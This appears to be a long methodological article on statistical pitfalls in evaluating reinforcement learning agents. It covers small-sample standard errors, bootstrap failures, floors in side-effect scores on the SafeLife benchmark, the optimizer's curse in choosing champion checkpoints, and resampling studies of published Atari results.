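With one agent and 100 levels, the method's standard error is more than four times 0.016, the value given by dividing 0.16 by √100. Adding 900 levels barely changes it, and playing each level ten times instead of once also makes almost no difference. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found similarly that, in simulated robot control with ten seeds and ten episodes per seed, more episodes reduced the variance only slightly.

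When there are very few test levels, the choice of levels adds substantial error that the formula *s*/√*n* does not capture. If the levels happen to be hard, all five runs score lower together, so their spread stays the same. In the row with five runs and five levels, the standard error estimated from the run averages would typically be 0.037, whereas the true figure for new levels is 0.065.

This shared error cancels when two methods play the same levels, but only to the extent that the levels affect both methods equally. If a set of levels lowers both methods' scores by 0.05, the difference between them does not change. But if one method copes better with spawners, the number of spawner levels in the test affects the difference.

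Reveron-Fonseca applied the model to 60 runs, 30 with a memory-equipped agent and 30 with a memoryless one, on a task that requires finding and picking up a red ball. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in final success. Comparing the agents by a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had "acquired" the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from the randomness of the test episodes. A policy near the threshold can pass one test and fail the next with the same weights.

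A standard error estimated from repeated runs reflects only the sources of variation that change between those runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three independent batches of data with eight seeds for each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in any of three settings. Most of the rest came from the choice of batch and from run-to-run variation that neither factor explained. Repeating the training with new seeds on one batch would therefore have left out an important source of variation. Turner and colleagues' shared curricula raise the same problem in SafeLife.

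### A ratio with a ceiling

A *t* interval for the reward ratio can extend above 1, the ratio's maximum. Three runs with ratios of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.92 have a mean of 0.96 and an interval of 0.87 to 1.05. Cutting the interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but doesn't make the method any better suited to scores close to a limit. One alternative is to convert each ratio *x* to its log-odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), compute the interval there and convert its endpoints back to ratios. This gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.998, which extends much further below the mean than above it. The new interval describes a typical run rather than the mean, and the method fails if any run scores exactly 1.

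Scores near a limit also have little room to vary. In its variance decomposition, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) warns that a method that fails every time has hardly any variation between seeds. Similarly, the reward ratio of a SafeLife agent that never moves would have a tiny standard error.

Two runs can rank differently depending on whether we average the levels' ratios of reward to possible reward or divide total reward by total possible reward. Suppose one run earns 12 of 30 points on a large level and all 10 on a small one, while another earns 24 of 30 and 2 of 10. The first run scores higher when we average the ratios (0.70 to 0.50), but the second scores higher when we divide the totals (0.65 to 0.55).

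| | Average of the two ratios | Total reward / total possible |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second run | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Dividing total reward by total possible reward and averaging the per-level ratios both give one number per run, so the standard error formula works for either as long as all runs play the same levels. When runs play different levels, the possible reward also varies between runs, and dividing totals across pooled runs gives more weight to runs whose levels offer more reward. Averaging ratios gives luck on small levels a large influence, because on a level with only two empty goal squares, a single square changes the ratio by 0.5.

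### A distance that starts above zero

The side-effect score is a distance, so random differences can push it above zero but not below. For the yellow cells that spawners produce, Wainwright and Eckersley put the score at about 0.1 with samples of 1,000 states, even if the agent does nothing. This baseline is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, so 4,000 states would reduce it to about 0.05.

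More training runs do not reduce the floor. If every run has a floor of 0.1, so does their average, and a score of 0.1 with a short error bar could come entirely from the floor. In the SafeLife results, for example, Wainwright and Eckersley's agent without a penalty scored 0.09 for yellow cells on the prune task with spawners, about the same as no interference. With λ = 0.5 it scored 0.91, because the penalty for changed cells rewarded the agent for removing newly grown patterns. At λ = 1.5, where the agent did almost nothing, the score fell back to 0.11.

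The floor is much lower for the green cells in the benchmark score, but it still matters for an agent that is nearly safe. Sampling noise raises the absolute difference between two densities that are truly equal, but it mostly averages out when they are far apart, because it raises some differences and lowers others. Subtracting the floor from every score would therefore overcorrect for careless agents. Testing an idle agent on the same levels and reporting its score next to the others avoids this problem.

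### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by treating the observed scores as if they were the whole population. For the five invented reward ratios, it works like this:

1. Draw five scores at random from the five, putting each one back before the next draw. One such resample is 0.55, 0.71, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.62.
2. Compute its mean, which is 0.67.
3. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000 to 10,000.
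4. The standard deviation of these means is the bootstrap standard error. The middle 95% of them form the percentile interval.

The bootstrap is popular because it requires no formula and works for almost any statistic. But it relies on the sample resembling the population, and a sample of five runs often doesn't. The five scores have 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples, few enough to compute the percentile interval exactly. That interval is 0.60 to 0.72, about a third narrower than the *t* interval of 0.57 to 0.75.

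The difference has two causes. First, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the bootstrap in effect divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which makes its standard error too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*). The standard error is 11% too small for five runs and 18% too small for three. Second, the percentile interval has no counterpart to the larger *t* multiplier. Drawing a million resamples would not help, because they would all come from the same five scores.

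With three runs, a bootstrap has only 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them contains the lowest score three times. That resample has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same holds for the highest score, so the interval always runs from the worst run to the best. If the scores have a symmetric distribution, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean in a quarter of experiments, so the interval contains the true mean at most 75% of the time.

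A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the seeds, then the test items within each seed. This uses the correct unit of observation, but three seeds still provide too little data. *How Much, Then Where* uses this method and acknowledges that the resulting distribution is discrete and its coverage is approximate.

The choice of interval can change a paper's conclusion. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a robot-control algorithm with five runs each. A *t*-test gave a *p*-value of 0.1, which is not significant by the usual standard, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero, indicating a difference. A later comparison with ten runs each also supported a real difference. But in small samples the bootstrap test too often finds differences that don't exist, so they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

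In a recent example, Sun and colleagues train microrobots to steer through simulated blood vessels and plot learning curves as the mean of ten runs ± 1.96 standard errors. They check this interval against a percentile bootstrap and find that the two agree closely. The check is weaker than it looks because both intervals are too narrow. With ten runs, the 1.96 interval is 13% narrower than the *t* interval, and the bootstrap interval is typically about 18% narrower. Sun and colleagues also try the formula with five runs, where the interval is 29% too narrow. Errors of this size would not overturn a large difference between two settings, but they could make a slight difference look established.

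The bootstrap fails for the best score among several runs. No resample can contain a score above the highest one observed, which is 0.74 in the invented runs. About two thirds of resamples from five runs include that score, so their maximum is exactly 0.74. This repetition comes from the resampling and gives very little information about how the best of five new runs would score.

### Failures that a small sample misses

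All these intervals are calculated from the observed spread, so they are badly wrong if some runs fail but the sample contains none of the failures. Suppose 80% of runs reach a reward ratio near 0.70 and 20% end near 0.05, a failure rate similar to that of the Mountain Car algorithm in *RLDISCOVER*. The true mean is 0.57. The chance that a sample contains no failures is 51% with three runs, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

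A researcher who sees five successes might report 0.70 ± 0.02, an interval well above 0.57. With one failure among the five runs, the interval would be 0.21 to 0.93, so a single run can determine whether the method looks dependable or very erratic. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, and ten out of ten with a rate of up to 26%.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a statistical test on five seeds could not establish that the outcomes fell into two groups (*p* = 0.38), and the second group became visible only with the tenth seed.

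Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained each method in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* with 50 seeds. In one test, the agent has to visit gene sites in a hidden order to cure a patient. A standard learning algorithm that could not track the order had an average return of 32.0, but its seeds formed a dense cluster of low scores and a broad spread of higher ones. At the end of training, 16 of the 50 seeds completed the hidden sequence in at most 15% of episodes. If that share holds for new seeds, about one in seven sets of five would contain no seed that performed this poorly.

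Corazza and colleagues also paired the seeds. Run number *i* of every method starts from the same random state, every policy plays the same 50 evaluation episodes, and the bootstrap resamples the 50 differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

so pairing narrows the interval to the extent that shared seeds make the two methods do well or badly together. Their method finished 0.1 points below a version that knew the hidden cause from the start, with an interval of −0.3 to +0.1 and returns of about 84. That supports a claim of near equality, which a handful of runs could rarely do. They tested mostly lightweight agents on small problems. Fifty runs of the PPO agent in Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments, at six hours each, would have taken 300 hours of processor time for one method on one task.

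### Reading the two scores together

In the invented example, the reward ratio and the side-effect score have a correlation of about 0.51 across the five runs, so the runs that did more of the task tended to do more damage. The two printed intervals, 0.57 to 0.75 and 0.29 to 0.43, don't show this correlation. A reader who combines them into a rectangle might assume that the corner with high reward and few side effects is as plausible as any other.

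A joint confidence region takes the correlation into account. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> be the distances of a candidate pair of true means from the observed means, in standard errors, and let *r* be the correlation. For two scores and five runs, the 95% region contains every pair for which

(*z*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*r* *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1 − *r*²) ≤ 25.5.

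At a reward ratio of 0.75, the corner with a side-effect score of 0.43 has a value of 10.2, well inside the region, while the corner with a score of 0.29 has a value of 31.4 and lies outside it. The data are compatible with a method that earns more reward and causes more side effects than the averages suggest, but much less compatible with one that earns more reward and causes fewer side effects.

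The limit of 25.5 is high because, with only five runs, a region must be large to contain both true means. Separate 95% intervals give a weaker guarantee, that both contain their true values in at least 90% of experiments. Raising that guarantee to 95% takes a multiplier of 3.50, which widens the intervals to 0.54–0.78 and 0.28–0.44.

The correlation also makes the SafeLife leaderboard's combined score less variable across runs. Leaving out episode length, that score averages −22.5 for these runs, with a standard error of 4.0 when calculated from the five combined scores. Combining the two separate standard errors as if the scores were independent would give 5.3.

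Printing the correlation next to the intervals helps only a little, because five runs are too few to estimate it well. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.68 to 0.96. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* gives separate intervals for each run's return and cost, which is common in research on safe agents. A table of the paired run scores takes little more space and lets readers calculate any combination they need.

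Readers can also use the pairs to spot a failed run that would otherwise make a method look safer. If a sixth run in the example had ended up idle, with a reward ratio of 0.02 and a side-effect score of 0.01, the correlation would rise from 0.51 to 0.96 and the average side-effect score would improve from 0.36 to 0.30.

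## Why a champion's recorded score is too good

A standard error describes how far a score may be off in either direction. Choosing a champion by its recorded score adds another error that, on average, makes the score too high. This happens even when every measurement is unbiased, and training more runs does not reduce it.

### From fair measurements to a biased champion

Suppose a researcher tests *k* candidates on the selection levels. Candidate *i* has a true score *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>, the average it would get over an unlimited supply of levels and episodes. Its recorded score is

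*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The noise *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> comes from the particular levels in the test and from chance within the episodes. It averages zero for each candidate, so no record is biased on its own. But a record can be high because the candidate is good or because it was lucky, so a researcher who picks the highest record favours luck as well as quality.

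Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *c* be the champion and *b* the candidate that is truly best. The champion has the highest record, so *x*<sub>*c*</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>*b*</sub>. Candidate *b* has the highest true score, so *μ*<sub>*b*</sub> ≥ *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>. Together these give

*x*<sub>*c*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>*b*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*b*</sub>.

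The right-hand side is the noise of one fixed candidate, which averages zero, so the champion's excess averages zero or more. The proof does not assume normal distributions, equal noise or independent candidates. For episode length or side effects, where lower is better, the signs reverse and the champion's recorded value is too low.

The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which is about business decisions. A firm that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate is disappointed on average, even if none of the estimates was biased. Smith and Winkler argued that their own field did not understand or appreciate this effect well. The idea was not entirely new, as the paper cites a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for investment projects and a 1971 paper on competitive bidding.

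Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this error maximization bias. Patterson and colleagues explain it with hyperparameter settings. If two settings are equally good and one happens to get a high estimate, the researcher reports the overestimate. With 100 or 1,000 identical settings, at least one overestimate becomes more likely, so the reported performance keeps rising although the algorithm hasn't changed. When the algorithm is a baseline, its inflated score may lead researchers to discard useful ideas.

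### The size of the excess

The simplest case has *k* equally good candidates whose noise is independent and normal, with standard deviation *s*. The expected excess is then *s* times a factor *a*<sub>*k*</sub> that depends only on the number of candidates. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral behind it, which for the highest of *k* values is

*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = *k* ∫ *x* *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> d*x*.

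Here *φ* is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The exponent is *k* − 1 because the other *k* − 1 candidates must all score lower than the champion.

The last column of the table applies the factor to a hypothetical case where every candidate has a true reward ratio of 0.66 and the noise is 0.02.

| Candidates | Factor *a*<sub>*k*</sub> | Champion's expected record |
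|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.671 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.691 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.705 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.725 |

In a run with 20 such checkpoints, each has about a 7% chance of a record of 0.69 or more, but the chance that at least one reaches it is 75%. The champion's expected record is 0.697, which is 0.037 too high. By symmetry, the worst checkpoint's expected record is 0.623. A policy of constant quality would therefore produce a learning curve that varies between 0.62 and 0.70 under these conditions.

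The factor grows quickly at first and then slowly. Going from one candidate to five increases it more than going from 50 to 1,000, so even a modest search noticeably biases the champion's recorded score.

Real noise may not be normal. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, quote a general upper limit on the bias, which is *s*√(*k* − 1) for independent candidates with equal noise. With 20 candidates and noise of 0.02, the limit is 0.087, more than twice the value for normal noise. They study the bias because it also occurs inside learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which repeatedly takes the highest of several estimated action values and carries the overestimates into later estimates.

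A small test set makes *s* large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a search agent checkpoint that answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions correctly, but only 55.6% of 500 questions. With 36 questions, *s* is about 8 percentage points, so the best of six or seven equally good checkpoints would be expected to score about 11 points too high, which matches the drop. The first test's questions could also have been easier by chance, which can cause such a drop even without selection among checkpoints.

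### Why more runs do not help

Suppose the researcher trains several runs and keeps the best of 20 checkpoints in each. The checkpoints within a run are equally good, but true scores vary between runs, with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Each champion's recorded score exceeds its true score by 0.037 on average, so the expected excess in the average over runs is also 0.037.

The spread of the champions' records is 0.071, almost entirely because of real differences between runs. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximate formula that puts the standard deviation of the highest of 20 normal values at about half that of a single value. Selection noise alone therefore has a spread of only about 0.01. The error bars don't show that the recorded scores are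 too high.

| Runs | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Actual coverage of 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.609 to 0.785 | about 85% |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.664 to 0.730 | about 40% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.683 to 0.711 | below 0.1% |

With five runs, the interval is wide enough to hide the problem. With 100 runs the researcher has excellent precision around the wrong number.

Comparing two methods cancels the bias only if both champions have the same expected excess. If one method's champion comes from 50 equally good checkpoints and the other's from 10, the first champion's expected excess is 0.014 larger with noise of 0.02. A method whose episodes vary more also has a larger expected excess, because its test results are noisier.

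*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training language models for mathematics and code, tests how much the selection rule affects its comparisons by scoring each method both at its best checkpoint and after a fixed amount of training. Using the best checkpoint raises scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the paper's own methods, so here the rule slightly favours the baselines. The main leads hold under either rule, but several differences of less than a point reverse. Some of the added points may be real, since a fixed amount of training can miss a method's true peak.

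### Real differences and shared levels

The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins regardless of the noise, so the noise in its score averages close to zero.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three candidates whose true scores are −Δ, 0 and Δ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that made their original figures too low. At Δ = 1, for instance, the expected excess is 0.54 rather than 0.22.

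| Separation Δ | Expected excess | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the noise in the reward ratio is 0.02, Δ = 1 means true scores such as 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68. The excess is still more than half of what it would be if the three candidates were equally good, and the researcher picks the wrong candidate about a quarter of the time.

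Early checkpoints are usually too much worse than later ones to win. If a run has 50 checkpoints but only the last 20 are close to the top, the factor for 20 is a better guide than the factor for 50.

Shared noise also reduces the bias. When all candidates play the same levels, an easy set of levels raises every record together and does not affect which one is highest. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each one's record is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The chance that at least one record is too high is 75% if the errors are independent, so the winner's record is too high on average. If the errors are identical, that chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

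For normal noise with the same correlation *r* between every pair of candidates, we can split the noise into a shared part and an individual part:

*ε*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*√*r* · *C* + *s*√(1 − *r*) · *U*<sub>*i*</sub>.

*C* is the same for everyone and *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is each candidate's own luck, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. *C* averages zero whoever wins. Only the individual part can influence the choice, so for equally good candidates the expected excess is

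*a*<sub>*k*</sub> · *s* · √(1 − *r*).

A rough calculation for SafeLife uses the same illustrative standard deviations as before: 0.12 between levels, 0.08 for the interaction between policy and level, and 0.06 between episodes. A candidate that plays 100 levels once has a standard error of 0.0156. Level difficulty accounts for 59% of the variance, so *r* is 0.59. The best of 20 equally good candidates has an expected excess of 0.019, compared with 0.029 if the same amount of noise were independent between candidates. On the five levels that SafeLife users play for progress checks, the expected excess is 0.083.

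Besides being tested on the same levels, neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are nearly the same network and may have the same strengths on the same boards, which raises *r* and lowers the bias further. The error they share still matters for predicting how the champion will do on new levels. It can make all the records too high, as when the selection levels were easy, or too low, so it belongs in the standard error.

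### A score that did not choose the champion

Researchers may choose a champion by one score and report another. Miret and colleagues, for example, chose champions by episode length and also reported reward and side effects. The reported score can still be biased, because the same episodes produced both scores and their noise may be correlated.

Call the noise in the selection score *ε*, with standard deviation *s*, and the noise in the other score *η*, with standard deviation *s*<sub>2</sub>. Let *ρ* be the correlation between them for the same candidate. For jointly normal noise, someone who knew *ε* would expect *η* to be *ρ*(*s*<sub>2</sub>/*s*)*ε*. The champion's *ε* averages *a*<sub>*k*</sub>*s*√(1 − *r*), so the expected bias in the other score is

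*ρ* · *s*<sub>2</sub> · *a*<sub>*k*</sub> · √(1 − *r*).

This assumes that the shared levels affect both scores in the same proportion. If they don't, it is safer to use only the noise that differs between candidates. If the champion was chosen for a low value, such as a short episode, the bias has the opposite sign.

Selecting for short episodes could make a champion's side effects look better or worse than they are. An agent that wanders for a long time has more opportunities to knock over green patterns. Length and damage are then positively correlated, so a checkpoint that finished early by luck probably also did less damage by luck, and its side effects look too good. But an agent may also finish early because, on those particular boards, it went straight through a green pattern instead of around it. The correlation is then negative, which makes the champion's side effects look worse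 than they are.

The table shows the size of the effect when the best of 20 equal checkpoints is chosen by length. Each checkpoint has a true side-effect score of 0.20, with independent noise of 0.03.

| Correlation of length and side effects | Expected record | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.172 | looks safer than it is |
| 0 | 0.200 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.228 | looks more harmful than it is |

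The effect on reward is just as uncertain. An agent that happens to find the goal squares quickly has short episodes and a high reward ratio, so the champion's reward looks too good. But SafeLife opens the exit once half the task is done, and an agent that happens to walk out then has a short episode with less reward. Which pattern is more common depends on the policy and the task, and Miret and colleagues do not report the correlations.

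Correlated noise is different from a real trade-off between policies. Miret and colleagues observe that policies with high performance often have high side effects. If choosing by length leads to a more active policy that really does more damage, its high side-effect score is accurate. Only luck that would not recur on fresh levels biases the score.

The SafeLife leaderboard is intended to encourage safe agents, but choosing a champion by its combined score biases both the reward and the side-effect score. If 20 equally good checkpoints have independent noise of 0.02 in reward and 0.03 in side effects, and episode length is left out, the leaderboard's weights turn these into 1.5 and 6 points of noise. Luck with side effects then mostly decides the winner, which makes the safety score less trustworthy than the reward. The champion's combined score is expected to be 11.5 points too high. Its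 reward ratio is too high by only 0.009, but its side-effect score is too low by 0.054, so a true score of 0.20 would typically appear as about 0.146.

### A record that cannot get worse

A running champion, such as the one in SARL, gives way only to a checkpoint with a better record. For a score where higher is better, the record after test *t* is

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>).

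A curve of *M*<sub>*t*</sub> never falls, and it rises even when the agent learns nothing. With a constant true score of 0.66 and independent noise of 0.02, the expected record goes from 0.660 at the first test to 0.683 after five, 0.697 after 20 and 0.705 after 50, which looks like slow but steady learning. The champion changes 2.6 times on average during the first 20 tests.

A curve of the running champion's score doesn't show when the agent gets worse. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots doing household tasks, saves about 20 checkpoints per run and tests each for 100 episodes. On the task of closing a dishwasher, the peak success rate of one method, DEAS, averages 97.0%, but its final rate is 27.2%. The running champion's score would have stayed at 97.0% during this decline.

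Over the nine main tasks, the best checkpoint beats the average of the last five by 13.6 points for DEAS and 5.5 for another method, DP. The standard error over 100 episodes is 5 points at a success rate of 50% and 3 points at 90%. If the noise were independent, the best score among 20 equally good checkpoints would therefore be too high by an average of 9 or 6 points, respectively. DP's gap could be mostly luck, although testing every checkpoint on the same 100 episode seeds probably reduces the effect of luck. The drop of 70 points on the dishwasher task is far too large to be noise. *BiGym 2.0* reports the average of the last five checkpoints because it fixed that rule in advance.

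Replaying the champion on the same levels at every test would let the curve fall, but it would remove only the luck within episodes. In the rough SafeLife calculation, that luck accounts for 36% of the individual noise variance, and the policy's fit to the particular levels accounts for the rest. One replay would therefore remove about 0.007 of the 0.019 excess on average, leaving 0.012.

There are good reasons to keep a running champion. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many implementations return the final policy, which may well not be the agent's best, and that researchers have rarely studied how reliable the rules for choosing a better one are. *For SALE* (2023) builds a running champion into a learning algorithm and compares policies by their worst result over a few training episodes instead of their average. This favours consistent policies, though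 a policy can still win through a lucky streak. The published score comes from separate test episodes, so it does not include that streak.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents to work in a computer terminal, uses validation tasks to pick each method's best checkpoint and scores that checkpoint on separate benchmarks. It notes that if a baseline gets worse late in training, its score still comes from the earlier peak, and it uses the full training curves to analyse stability separately.

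### What choosing really gains

A champion may be better than the other candidates as well as luckier. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies checkpoints of language models, defines *selection gains* by splitting the test items in half, choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on both, relative to a fixed reference checkpoint. The gain on the half used for choosing is the apparent gain. The gain on the other half estimates the true gain, and the difference between the two is the bias.

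A simple model shows what determines the split. Suppose the candidates' true scores are normal with standard deviation *τ*, and their individual noise has standard deviation *s*. The records then have a standard deviation of √(*τ*² + *s*²), and the champion's expected lead over the average candidate is

apparent gain = *a*<sub>*k*</sub> √(*τ*² + *s*²).

A share *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²) of this lead is real and the rest is selection bias. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment follows the same reasoning and gives less weight to noisier estimates.

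| Choice | True spread *τ* | Noise *s* | Apparent gain | True gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 equal checkpoints | 0 | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Best of 20 similar checkpoints | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Best of 20 varied checkpoints | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Best of 5 runs | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.006 |

Choosing among runs can yield a much better policy because seeds make a real difference, but choosing among late checkpoints of one run may yield little improvement because they are often similar. Applying the same discount to every champion's score would therefore discount the best of five well-tested runs too much and the best of 20 near-identical checkpoints too little.

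In this model, adding candidates always improves the champion on average, since the new ones are as good as the old ones. But when a search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, continuing it can make the champion worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each. For each one, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which estimates the error on new data by repeatedly holding out part of the sample. The cross-validation error fell on average throughout the search, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted peculiarities of the sample.

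A search over more settings has more ways to fit noise. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on the heart data set, one with a single scale setting and one with a separate scale for each of the 13 inputs. The more flexible classifier scored better on the selection criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but it misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one. The simpler classifier is a special case of the flexible one, so the search could in principle have found it.

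Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as a lack of bias. When they increased the validation set from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen settings were closer to the true optimum. This is a reason to choose a SafeLife champion on many levels, even if the published score is measured separately. Using more selection levels reduces the bias in the champion's recorded score and makes the champion more likely to be a good policy.

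### The best of five runs

In the last row of the table, the best of five runs has an expected recorded score of 0.745 and an expected true score of 0.738. Anyone who uses that particular policy can expect nearly all of the apparent improvement over the average of 0.66.

The expected score of a sixth run is still 0.66. If the runs differ only in their seeds, each of the six is equally likely to be the best, so the new run has a one-in-six chance of beating the previous champion. Publishing 0.745 as the method's result would lead readers to expect a score that most people who train with it won't reach, even if the researcher had tested all five policies on a million levels.

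The champion is a single run, so it also has no standard error across runs. The formula for the standard deviation divides by *n* − 1, which is zero when *n* is 1. A standard error over levels is no substitute, and *Credit Where It Matters* gives the same caution about the standard deviation over its three repeated evaluations of each chosen checkpoint.

The spread of all five runs doesn't give the champion's standard error either, because dividing it by √5 gives the standard error of their average, not of the best score. If scores are normally distributed, Balakrishnan and colleagues' approximation puts the standard deviation of the best of five at 0.67 times that of a single run. Here that is about 0.05, so another researcher who trained five new runs and kept the best could easily record 0.70 or 0.79. Estimating this spread directly would mean repeating the whole procedure, and three repetitions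 would take 15 runs to produce only three champions.

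## Experiments that draw small samples from many runs

The calculations so far assume that the scores of training runs follow a convenient distribution, usually the normal one. Resampling studies use scores from real training runs instead. Researchers train one method many times, often 100 or more, and treat the average score of all the runs as the true value. They then draw a few runs at random, analyse them as if they were the only ones, and repeat this thousands of times. Each draw imitates a small published experiment, and the researchers can compare its result with the average of all the runs.

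The share of small samples that give a wrong answer measures how often experiments of that size are wrong. The same design can also measure the coverage of a confidence interval, or how often two methods are ranked in the wrong order.

The results apply only to the tasks and methods in the pool, and the pool only approximates the full distribution of runs. The average of 100 runs has a standard error of a tenth of the standard deviation across runs. If one run in a hundred fails badly, 37% of 100-run pools contain no such failure.

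### Two groups from the same runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), call this perhaps the paper's most shocking result. The result mattered because, as Colas and colleagues point out, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's group reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only the best runs.

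A single split shows that such a difference can arise by chance, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly find a difference in about six of them.

Colas and colleagues measured the false positive rate. They begin with an example from their own work, in which they compared two sets of five runs of the same code on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, as if they came from different algorithms. A *t*-test gave a *p*-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. Both results counted as a significant difference by the usual standard.

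Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested them against each other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time, twice the stated rate of 5%. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues suspect that this small excess arose because the scores formed two clusters.

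Tests on small samples also miss real differences. For two versions of the algorithm whose averages differed by 1,382 points, Colas and colleagues calculated that a *t*-test would miss the difference 51% of the time with five runs of each version and 19% of the time with ten. These figures match a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction. By the same formula, the more common two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten.

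Calculating how many runs an experiment needs requires a standard deviation, which normally comes from a small pilot study. If the pilot's estimate is 40% too low, a researcher who needs 17 runs per method will plan for seven. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than many papers use for their main results.

### Published medians on Atari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) used this design to check other researchers' published results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives the agent only two to three hours of play per game. Papers on this benchmark rescale each score so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then average the runs within each game and usually report the median across games.

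Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game and drew 100,000 samples of each size from those runs. The published medians for these algorithms came from five, ten or twenty runs, and some were far above or below the expected median for that many runs. OTR had a higher published median than DER, but DER looks better over 100 runs, so the published order may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a dependable median on this benchmark requires 50 to 100 runs.

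Part of the error is a bias, which would remain even if many laboratories averaged their five-run medians. Suppose three games have true scores of 0.15, 0.20 and 1.00, and each measured average is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or too low. The true median is 0.20. The third game always scores highest, so the measured median is the higher of the other two scores, which averages 0.24. Taking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result, just as it does when researchers select a champion. With other sets of scores, the bias can go the other way. For SPR, one of the five algorithms, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over a competitor.

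### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs of each, it averages 65 of the 130 scores, while the median depends on one or two games. One game with an enormous score can dominate an ordinary mean but not the interquartile mean. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected interquartile mean by only 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the median.

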